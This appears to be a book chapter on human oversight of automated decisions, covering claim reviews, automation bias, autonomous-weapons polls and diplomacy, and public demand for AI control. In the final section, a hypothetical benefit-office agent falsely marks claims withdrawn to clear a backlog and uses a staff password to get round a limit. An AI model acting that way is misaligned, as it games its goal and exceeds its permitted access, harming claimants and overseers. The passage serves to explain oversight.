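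ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors could refuse claims for certain tests without opening the patient's file. A program checked whether the patient's illness was on a list of illnesses for which Cigna accepted the test. If it wasn't, the claim went to a doctor, who signed refusals in batches. Internal records showed that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

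Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster. Former Cigna doctors confirmed the quick refusals. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

Most of the refusals based on the list may have been correct, despite the speed of the reviews, and Muney said that reviewing each one by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. But a proper review could find a mistake, as van Terheyden's appeal shows. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test was justified, and Cigna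 paid. In one document, however, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

### Deferring to the machine and overruling it

Even reviewers with more time may agree too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine and check its work less carefully. It can lead an officer to follow bad advice against the evidence, as when he confirms Ruth's refusal although her file contains a letter from a women's refuge. It can also lead him to overlook a problem the computer didn't flag, such as an obvious fraud. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites research showing that automation bias persists after training, and even after explicit instructions to verify the machine's results.

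But people also overrule machines, often for bad reasons. According to Green, judges in several parts of the United States frequently jailed defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

A European Commission experiment shows that a reviewer can resist a machine's advice and still be influenced by its bias. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Another 528 people had already played the applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes, to represent doing a job, and deciding how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose which one in each pair to hire or lend to, and was paid according to how well one of their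 chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from an AI that considered both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as closely as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendation.

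This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no preference by gender, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove bias about nationality. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concluded that the professionals had shown algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. No one got a real job or loan, so the effects may differ in size in a bank. But reviewers who often disagree with a machine are not necessarily removing its bias.

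Reviewers may also be selective about which advice they accept. Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in which people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively. Whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm made no significant difference. A later study of Dutch civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find this pattern, possibly because the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

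People seem more likely to follow a machine's suggestions when nothing in the file contradicts them. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five candidates to interview, sometimes with suggestions from a simulated AI that was racially biased. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, so people could follow the AI without picking anyone unsuitable, and their choices reflected its bias.

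Staff in a real office have done better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines decisions that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made when their algorithm gave erroneous scores. The algorithm predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home because of abuse or neglect. Green acknowledges that staff were able to override many of its errors. They presumably had more to go on than the score, since they also had a report about the family.

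### People and AI compared with either alone

Whether a human check improves accuracy depends partly on how good the machine is on its own. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together improved the results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made them worse when the AI was better.

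Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with generative AI only, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

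On these averages, a benefit office whose caseworkers do everything by hand would probably gain by giving them AI. If the office already had an AI that decided claims better than the caseworkers did, asking them to review its decisions would probably make the results less accurate.

The averages are a rough guide, because results varied widely and many of the tasks, some of them creative, had little in common with approving a claim. The comparison with the better performer also relies on hindsight, since a real office may not know in advance whether its staff or its software is better. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

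Results were better when people and AI divided the work. In Ruth's case, the computer could check her savings against the limit and a caseworker could ask why she had moved twice. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

### When review removes errors and when it adds them

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 10% of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 40% of the errors, and wrongly overrules 3% of the correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 400 of the 1,000 errors but adds 270, leaving 870. If the reviewer wrongly overruled 5% of the correct decisions instead, that would add 450 errors and leave 1,050, more than the 1,000 the machine made alone.

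The table shows what the same reviewer, with his 40% and 3%, would do to the work of better and worse machines.

| Machine's errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct decisions he spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 |
| 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 200 | 80 | 294 | 414 |

If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *s* the share of correct decisions he spoils, review reduces the number of errors only when

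*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

This reviewer corrects as many decisions as he spoils when the machine is wrong about 7% of the time. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, he can spoil at most about 8 of every 1,000 correct decisions without making things worse. Green describes this difficulty when he says that offices adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask people to check the predictions.

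The calculation also shows why counting disagreements is a poor test of a reviewer. Some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. In the last row of the table, the reviewer overrules 374 decisions and is right about only 80 of them, while a perfect reviewer would overrule 200. A doctor who signs everything unread neither corrects errors nor adds any, but the patients get letters suggesting that a doctor has considered their claims.

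An office can do much better by choosing which decisions to review. Refusing everyone with Ruth's score is wrong 70% of the time. If the same reviewer checked 1,000 of these refusals, he would get 280 honest people their money and mistakenly pay nine fraudulent claimants. If he instead reviewed 1,000 claimants with a score of 4, whom the computer would pay, he would stop 16 of the 40 fraudulent claims but refuse about 29 honest ones. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a report from HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, similarly argues that banks particularly need human judgement in ambiguous cases.

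These totals count every error equally. An office that thinks refusing an honest claimant is much worse than paying a fraudulent one might accept a reviewer who makes more errors overall, if most of them are overpayments.

### Being heard when accuracy doesn't improve

People may want review for reasons the error count doesn't measure. Daniel wants a hearing, a chance of mercy, and someone to answer for the decision. Someone who cares about these things could accept the last row of the table, where review adds 214 errors, because a person would have considered each of the 10,000 cases. That position is reasonable, but it's harder to hold for the people affected by those errors.

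The value of human review also depends on the reviewer doing more than signing. A doctor signed the decision refusing van Terheyden, but nobody heard his case. If a review is worth having because someone listens, the reviewer needs time to listen and the power to act on what they hear, even if the office has given up on reducing mistakes.

Human review can weaken accountability by giving an institution someone junior to blame. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the chief's department had decided to use the system.

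An office that mainly wants to allow for mercy could let reviewers overrule the machine only in favour of the person affected, much as California's law on dismissals does. Under such a rule, American judges could not have jailed people whom the algorithm would have released.

### Time, authority, information and independent evidence

Reviewers need enough time to disagree with the machine. Earlier research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that people rely more on a machine when they are under time pressure or the task is complex. An office can therefore weaken a review by giving each reviewer more cases, without changing any rule.

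Reviewers also need authority, which Australia's aged-care assessors lack, but formal authority may not be enough. When Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study, the interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many claims they had handled, and a doctor who stopped to read files would presumably have looked slow. People seem less prone to automation bias when they have to justify their decisions to others, so it matters whether reviewers are held accountable for their mistakes or only for their speed.

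The professionals in the European experiment also asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out to be right. A caseworker who never learns what happened to the people he refused cannot find out that he is too suspicious.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Green cites studies in which explaining an algorithm's recommendation made people trust it more, even when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. Both could be true if explanations mainly persuade people to follow the AI, which improves their results when the AI is better than they are. But that wouldn't help a reviewer catch the AI's mistakes.

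Evidence that the machine didn't use probably helps a reviewer most. An officer who sees only the four entries behind Ruth's score can check the addition, but he has to ring her to find out why she moved. The outside doctor read van Terheyden's medical record. The payroll records in Britain's Child Benefit pilot served the same purpose.

Reviewers also do better if they think about the case before they see the machine's answer. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision. But the reviewer then has to do much of the work that the machine was supposed to save.

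An office can test its reviewers by giving them some cases whose correct answers it already knows. It can then count the errors they catch and the correct decisions they spoil, and put the results into the calculation above. Green wants to make something similar compulsory. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify it in writing and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would have to be able to review and approve both.

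Green also argues that if an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. That is good advice for faults that affect many people in the same way, such as Robodebt's averaging of income. It helps Daniel less, because an authority could improve its model for years without asking why he refused an order.

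## Public opinion and diplomacy on autonomous weapons

Nobody can undo a missile strike, so people who want human control over weapons want it before the weapon fires. In most of the countries where pollsters have asked, more people oppose autonomous weapons than support them. About a hundred governments want a treaty to restrict them. But at a November 2026 meeting in Geneva, the members of the main arms convention on the subject could agree only to work for two more years on rules that may not be binding.

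### The Ipsos surveys

In early 2017, in late 2018 and around the end of 2020, the polling company Ipsos asked online volunteers the same question about how they felt about the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems in war. The last two surveys were for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban such weapons. Before answering, people read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons and that, unlike current drones, they would select and attack targets without human intervention, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

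Average opposition was 56% in 2017 and 61% in both later surveys. The table shows the percentage opposed in some of the countries. The earlier figures come from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents* (2019), and the later ones from Ipsos and the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots.

| Country | 2018 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 78 | 73 |
| Hungary | 74 | 70 |
| Sweden | 71 | 76 |
| China | 60 | 53 |
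| Russia | 59 | 58 |
| Great Britain | 54 | 56 |
| United States | 52 | 55 |
| Israel | 41 | 53 |
| Average of all countries surveyed | 61 | 61 |

India was the only country where a majority supported autonomous weapons, at 56% in the last survey. As in other online surveys, the Indian, Chinese, Russian and Turkish samples did not represent their countries' whole populations.

The average stayed steady, but opinion in some countries changed a lot. Comparing the 2019 release with Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* shows that support fell between 2017 and 2018 from 47% to 32% in China and from 34% to 24% in the United States. Opposition in Israel then rose by 12 points in two years. With only 500 Israelis in each survey, chance could explain part of that rise but probably not all of it. People with settled moral views don't usually change their minds so quickly,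 so perhaps many respondents hadn't thought about the subject before Ipsos asked.

Ipsos also gave opponents a list of reasons and let them choose several. In the last survey, 66% chose the statement that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% were concerned that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about technical failures. The 66% figure, which campaigners often quote, is a share of opponents and amounts to about 40% of everyone surveyed. Human Rights Watch (2021), which co-founded the campaign, reported total opposition as 62% rather than 61%, a negligible difference.

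The figure was higher in an October 2019 YouGov poll about government policy. Asked whether their country should work towards an international ban, 73% of respondents in ten European countries, including Germany, Italy and Norway, said yes. Human Rights Watch (2019) noted that all ten governments agreed on the importance of human control over force, but that none was working for new law. Unlike poll respondents, governments have to consider how their allies will react and what their enemies will build.

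### Which military uses people accept

A question about autonomous weapons alone can't show whether people object to the autonomy or to the weapon. Someone who opposes all bombing, for example, will also oppose bombing by machine. A newer survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), reduces this problem by asking the same people about several military uses of AI. Ipsos conducted the survey online in January 2026 with 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries.

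Each respondent rated how appropriate six uses were, on a seven-point scale. Three were non-lethal, such as analysing satellite images to find supply routes. The three lethal uses were identifying possible targets for air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". People preferred the non-lethal uses, and approved less as the machine did more by itself. The fully autonomous system was rated least appropriate in all nine countries.

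People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to approve of military AI. This view predicted their answers better than any other factor measured, including general willingness to use military force. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for approval of the fully autonomous system and made little difference for the other five. So people who reject killing by machine may still accept a machine that tells an officer where to aim, much as Americans who reject diagnosis by AI alone accept AI diagnosis when a doctor checks it.

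However, the six descriptions differed in more than lethality and autonomy. The fully autonomous system destroyed "enemy units on the battlefield", while the target-finding AI only prepared for future strikes. People may have disliked the immediate destruction as well as the lack of a human decision-maker. A cleaner test would describe the same attack twice and change only who approved it.

Jungherr and colleagues also expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of its military use, but they were slightly more supportive. The researchers suggest that these people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. Someone who thinks a weapon is dangerous might want their own army to have it before the enemy does. Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers on any scale.

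### How a military need changes the answers

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, tested how much opposition to autonomous weapons depends on circumstances. He started from a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, which asked Americans how they felt about these weapons and let them explain in their own words. A majority were opposed. According to Good Authority, soldiers, veterans and their families were more opposed than civilians, which suggests that the objection doesn't just come from people who know nothing about war.

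Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, put a similar question to a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit). Among participants given no further information, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Others read that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and Horowitz concluded that public opposition depends on context.

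In a 2016 Duck of Minerva blog post, *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, Carpenter objected that Horowitz's experiment was one-sided. No participants had read about a weapon that malfunctioned or killed civilians, although people in her own survey had worried about such things. Horowitz replied that he had left out negative information because her survey had already established that people were opposed, and he wanted to see whether anything could change their minds. He added that his descriptions reflected arguments political leaders might make in a real debate.

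Both are right about what they measured. *How to Engage the Public* (2015) distinguishes between asking about a particular application of a weapon and asking about the nature of the technology. Horowitz's descriptions were of particular applications. They can show what might persuade people to accept an autonomous weapon in some war, but not that people think it is permissible for machines to kill.

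Later research suggests that Horowitz's result wasn't limited to Americans. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

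People seem to object to more than an autonomous weapon's mistakes. In Bigman and Gray's missile study, readers still preferred the colonel when the computer's strike succeeded. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes depends on moral conviction, and on whether they care about what the weapon is or what it does. Better test results should reassure someone who fears a stray missile but do little for someone who thinks that no machine may choose whom to kill.

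### Polls and the Martens clause

These disagreements about survey method matter in law because of the Martens clause, which is named after a Russian diplomat and first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899. It holds, roughly, that where no treaty covers a practice in war, the principles of international law still protect people, and that those principles come partly from "the dictates of the public conscience". So a weapon isn't automatically lawful just because nobody had thought of it when the treaties were written.

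Human Rights Watch used the clause to argue that if the public conscience condemns killing by machine, such weapons are already suspect and states should explicitly prohibit them. Polls seem like the obvious way to find out what the public conscience condemns.

Horowitz thought it was too early to draw that conclusion, because an opinion that changes when someone mentions the safety of troops isn't firm enough to support it. Many respondents know little about the subject, and their answers may not express any real attitude. He thought anyone who claims to speak for humanity should meet a high standard of proof.

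Carpenter replies that a conscience is different from a preference, and she compares autonomous weapons to torture. Some Americans become more likely to approve of torture if a pollster tells them that it works and that a bomb is about to go off, but this hardly shows that they never had a moral objection, since fear sometimes overrides conscience. She thinks pollsters should ask a neutral question and then study people's reasons. When she did so, opponents tended to give moral reasons, while most supporters wanted to protect their own forces.

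She has the better argument about the meaning of "conscience", but it also weakens the campaign's headline figure, because the 61% includes people whose main worry was a technical fault. The 40% who said that machines should not be allowed to kill are closer to what the clause is about, though they chose that answer from a list instead of thinking of it themselves. Duck of Minerva readers who commented on the exchange raised the more basic problem that lawyers don't agree on what the clause means or whether any survey could measure it.

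Horowitz's findings may be more useful for predicting whether a democracy would comply with a treaty once its government tells citizens that breaking it would save their soldiers. Answers given under that kind of pressure are probably a better forecast than answers given in peacetime, although peacetime answers may be better evidence of conscience.

### Whether such weapons could spare civilians

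Some people support autonomous weapons on moral grounds, because a machine might kill fewer civilians. Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, granted that a machine wouldn't kill out of panic or revenge. It also has no life to protect, so its designers could make it wait until it was sure. If it did make fewer mistakes, banning it would lead to more deaths, and campaigners would have to explain that to the people affected.

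One objection is that autonomous weapons may not perceive what an attacker must know to follow the laws of war. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. A combatant can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that a weapon may not take such a change into account. This objection is about present machines, so better sensors and software could meet some of it, and anyone who relies on it has to accept that a future test could refute it.

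A reply that is harder to answer is that a weapon with a lower error rate can still kill more civilians if it is used more often. Suppose an air force's crews kill 6 civilians for every 100 strikes, and an autonomous system would kill 4. Over 1,000 strikes, the system would kill 40 civilians instead of 60. But if it makes strikes so quick and cheap that the air force carries out 2,000, it would kill 80. More strikes might also end the war sooner, so neither the lower error rate nor the higher total settles the matter.

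AI may already be increasing the pace of attacks. Jungherr and colleagues write that the United States reportedly used AI to help select targets for its 2026 air strikes on Iran, and that reports credited the AI with letting it hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. Reports of civilian casualties followed. The case suggests that keeping people in charge of attacks won't by itself keep the number of attacks down, though it isn't evidence about fully autonomous weapons, since the AI apparently supported human decisions.

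Experts and activists disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that experts told the German news agency DPA there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. But activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had already appeared in some conflict zones, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. An outsider who sees a drone hit a truck can't tell whether a person approved the strike.

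### The campaign and "meaningful human control"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 and had 172 member organisations in 65 countries by 2021. It objects to more than accidents, and in 2024 it warned that machines "dehumanize" their targets and reduce them "to data points" (quoted in Lushenko 2025, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*). Gisel of the Red Cross makes the same complaint about weapons that target people. This complaint is similar to what Canadians and Americans told pollsters about computers in 1971, and to the dignity argument of Asaro and Heyns.

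Campaigners and sympathetic governments also needed a positive demand, and settled on "meaningful human control". Nearly everyone can support the phrase, partly because people mean different things by it.

In an invented case, Captain Lena Vogt launches a loitering munition, a missile that circles until it finds a target. She sets it to spend up to two hours searching 40 square kilometres for an enemy radar. After 90 minutes, it detects one on an airport control tower that also guides civilian flights, and dives at it.

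On the strictest view, Vogt lacked control because she never saw the tower or approved the attack. On a looser view, she exercised control by choosing the type of target, the area and the time limit, provided she knew enough about the area to predict what the missile would find there. Someone else might say she had control as long as she could have called off the attack. The American defence department's policy refers instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows for cases where the appropriate level is low.

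Requiring approval for every shot would be impractical for some weapons that few people object to. A warship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile before a sailor could approve the shot. Gisel points out that such systems have existed for decades and that their risks are fairly limited, because they are used at sea against missiles with identifiable signatures. The sailors supervise the system as a whole.

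Approval can also be worthless when an operator has ten seconds to confirm each target and sees only the machine's label. A person has still approved every strike, just as a doctor signed each of Cigna's refusals. Jungherr and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, hold that the person must be able to understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, step in when something goes wrong, and answer for the result.

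Definitions of the weapons also differ. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) defines them as weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, which could include the system with the ten-second operator. Ipsos described weapons that attack "without human intervention", which would exclude it. A government could promise never to use the weapons that 61% of people oppose and still deploy many that the campaign wants to ban.

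In September 2026, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending a draft in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* ("Russia did not drop its objections").

### The consensus rule

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, and has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

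In December 2021, the convention's review conference failed to start negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty and instead scheduled ten days of meetings on the subject for 2022. Human Rights Watch blamed the failure mainly on Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which got little support. By the time of the conference, 40 countries had called for new international law.

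A treaty won't restrain the main producers of a weapon if they reject it. The consensus rule means that whatever the convention adopts has at least their formal agreement, but it also lets them block agreement indefinitely.

### Geneva, November 2026

The next review conference opened on 16 November 2026. By then, the governmental experts who prepared it had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted binding rules by the end of the year.

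Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand. A Western diplomat had told Reuters beforehand that Moscow meant to challenge the European Union's right to speak (Moise, 2026, *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva*).

The proposals before the conference differed mainly on whether the result should be binding and on how long it should take.

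| Proposal | Legal status | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding | One year |
| President of the conference | Binding protocol | Two years |
| United States | Non-binding | Five years |
| Mandate adopted on 21 November | Left open | Two years |

The United States held that existing international law provides a framework, so guidelines would be enough. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegation had looked for a statement everyone could accept, but that the Russians had deliberately dragged out the talks. Both governments opposed binding rules, but the Russian delegation seems to have done more to prevent any agreement.

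A diverse group of countries supported a treaty. Anews reports the campaign's count of more than 95 supporters, and RBC-Ukraine lists China, Iran and Ukraine among those that backed a new protocol or were ready to. Accounts differ on where the large European states stood. Moise writes that Britain, France and Germany supported negotiations without deciding whether the result should be binding. IBTimes UK reports that France and Germany were among the countries demanding a timetable for binding rules, while RBC-Ukraine reports that all three preferred a non-binding deal. The three governments may have kept their positions vague enough for reporters to interpret them differently.

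Some delegates objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose a weaker one, which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives as "develop" and the Associated Press as "elaborate". A group of governmental experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. They could recommend a binding protocol, but they also work by consensus, so the governments that prevented one in 2026 can do so again.

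Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants binding rules that ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and that restrict the rest. Under such rules, Vogt's radar-hunting missile might remain legal with limits on where and for how long it could search. The warship's defences would probably remain legal too.

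Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. The campaign has suggested using the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. But the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one. Supporters have to decide whether they prefer a strong treaty without those countries or a weak text with them. A strong treaty might at least make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

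The polls have had little visible effect on diplomacy. In the last Ipsos survey, 58% of Russians, 55% of Americans and 53% of Israelis opposed autonomous weapons, but all three governments opposed binding rules in 2026. Few people are likely to choose a party because of its policy on these weapons, and Russians can't easily vote their government out. Diplomats therefore risk very little by ignoring the surveys, although campaigners can quote them.

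### Limits set by a company

A supplier can also try to limit how an army uses its product. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had a public dispute with the American defence department over restrictions it wanted to place on military uses of its systems, as Jungherr and colleagues recount.

A company can write a restriction into a contract without the approval of 128 governments, and it may know better than its customer where its system fails. But the company is unelected and can drop the restriction when business is bad. A government that dislikes the terms can also look for another supplier, whereas a treaty would bind it whichever company it bought from.

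The surveys don't show that everyone who opposes autonomous weapons supports such restrictions. Jungherr and colleagues asked which military uses of AI were appropriate, but none of the six ratings concerned who should set the limits. An American who thinks a machine should never choose whom to kill could still think that Congress, not a software company, should forbid it.

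## The demand that AI as a whole stay under human control

Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons still expect to control the weapons they buy, but some people fear losing control of AI altogether, whatever its task. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines. He added that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

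For decades this was mainly a subject for specialists and film-makers. It became a practical question when companies began to sell agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out many steps themselves. Ruth's benefit office can't lose control of a model that adds four numbers and stops. But suppose the office tells an agent to clear a backlog of 5,000 claims, and gives it access to the claims database and staff email. The agent might mark claims as withdrawn because that is the quickest way to clear the backlog, or use a staff member's password to get round a limit. A right to have a person reconsider Ruth's claim would do little about either. If the agent takes 40,000 steps in a day, an officer who spent ten seconds checking each one would need 111 hours. Officers can't review every step, so they have to limit what the agent can reach, watch for signs of trouble, and be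 able to stop it.

### Polls on speed and control

About eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, in a survey the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026 with a probability sample of 2,140 adults. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points (AP, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), so chance can't explain these majorities.

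The second result is less informative than it looks, because hardly anyone would argue for AI outside human control and the question didn't mention a downside. People could also call everything on the list important, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. When a pollster made voters choose, they leaned towards worrying about economic disruption rather than AI falling out of human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026). Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up the film *Terminator* when he spoke to AP, but said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to AI.

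Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reports a 2025 Gallup finding that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Because the question mentioned slower development, this is better evidence that people would give something up for such rules, though some of them may have been thinking of stolen passwords rather than AI escaping human control.

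Other pollsters have made people choose between caution and speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which the alternative to caution was staying ahead of countries like China. A Reuters/Ipsos poll asked 1,277 adults about a slowdown and, separately, about safety and global leadership, as reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The table also includes a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for regulation, from Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, and a poll from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

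| Poll | Cautious answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow AI down: 72% | Speed it up: 8% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop it carefully: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead: about 20% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Advancing too quickly: 63% | Too slowly: 2% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | A slowdown would be good: 55% | It would be bad: 13% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Safe development matters more: 73% | Staying ahead matters more: 23% |
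| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Developing too fast: 64% | Too slow: 8% |

A poll's wording seems to affect its results more than its sponsor does. The campaigners' 72% falls between Pew's and Fox News's results. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, support for caution was 18 points higher when people chose between two priorities than when they judged a slowdown. About a third of respondents didn't say whether a slowdown would be good or bad, so many Americans who put safety first may not have decided how to achieve it.

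Pew's February figure and AP-NORC's September figure are almost the same, even though AI agents were reported to have broken into real companies over the summer. The polls' samples and wording differ a little, but a large shift would probably have shown up. The breaches may have made already worried people more worried without persuading many others.

Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said it was. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 64'ü yapay zekanın çok hızlı geliştiğini düşünüyor* ("64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast"). President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have influenced Republicans. But part of the change could come from the samples, since YouGov polls online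 volunteers and AP-NORC doesn't.

Few pollsters have asked about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a survey of Americans on "superhuman AI". Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone had proved it safe. A majority still expected superhuman AI to arrive.

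By contrast, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans in a September 2026 poll wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A pause "until safety is proven" sounds temporary, which may make it easier to support than a stop. But there is no agreed standard of proof, so such a pause could last indefinitely.

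### Machines in place of politicians

Some surveys suggest that people would give machines far more power than this. For *European Tech Insights* (2021), IE University in Spain asked people whether they would support replacing some members of parliament with an AI that had access to respondents' data. Fifty-one percent of Europeans said yes, as did about two-thirds of Spaniards, but 69% of British respondents were against it.

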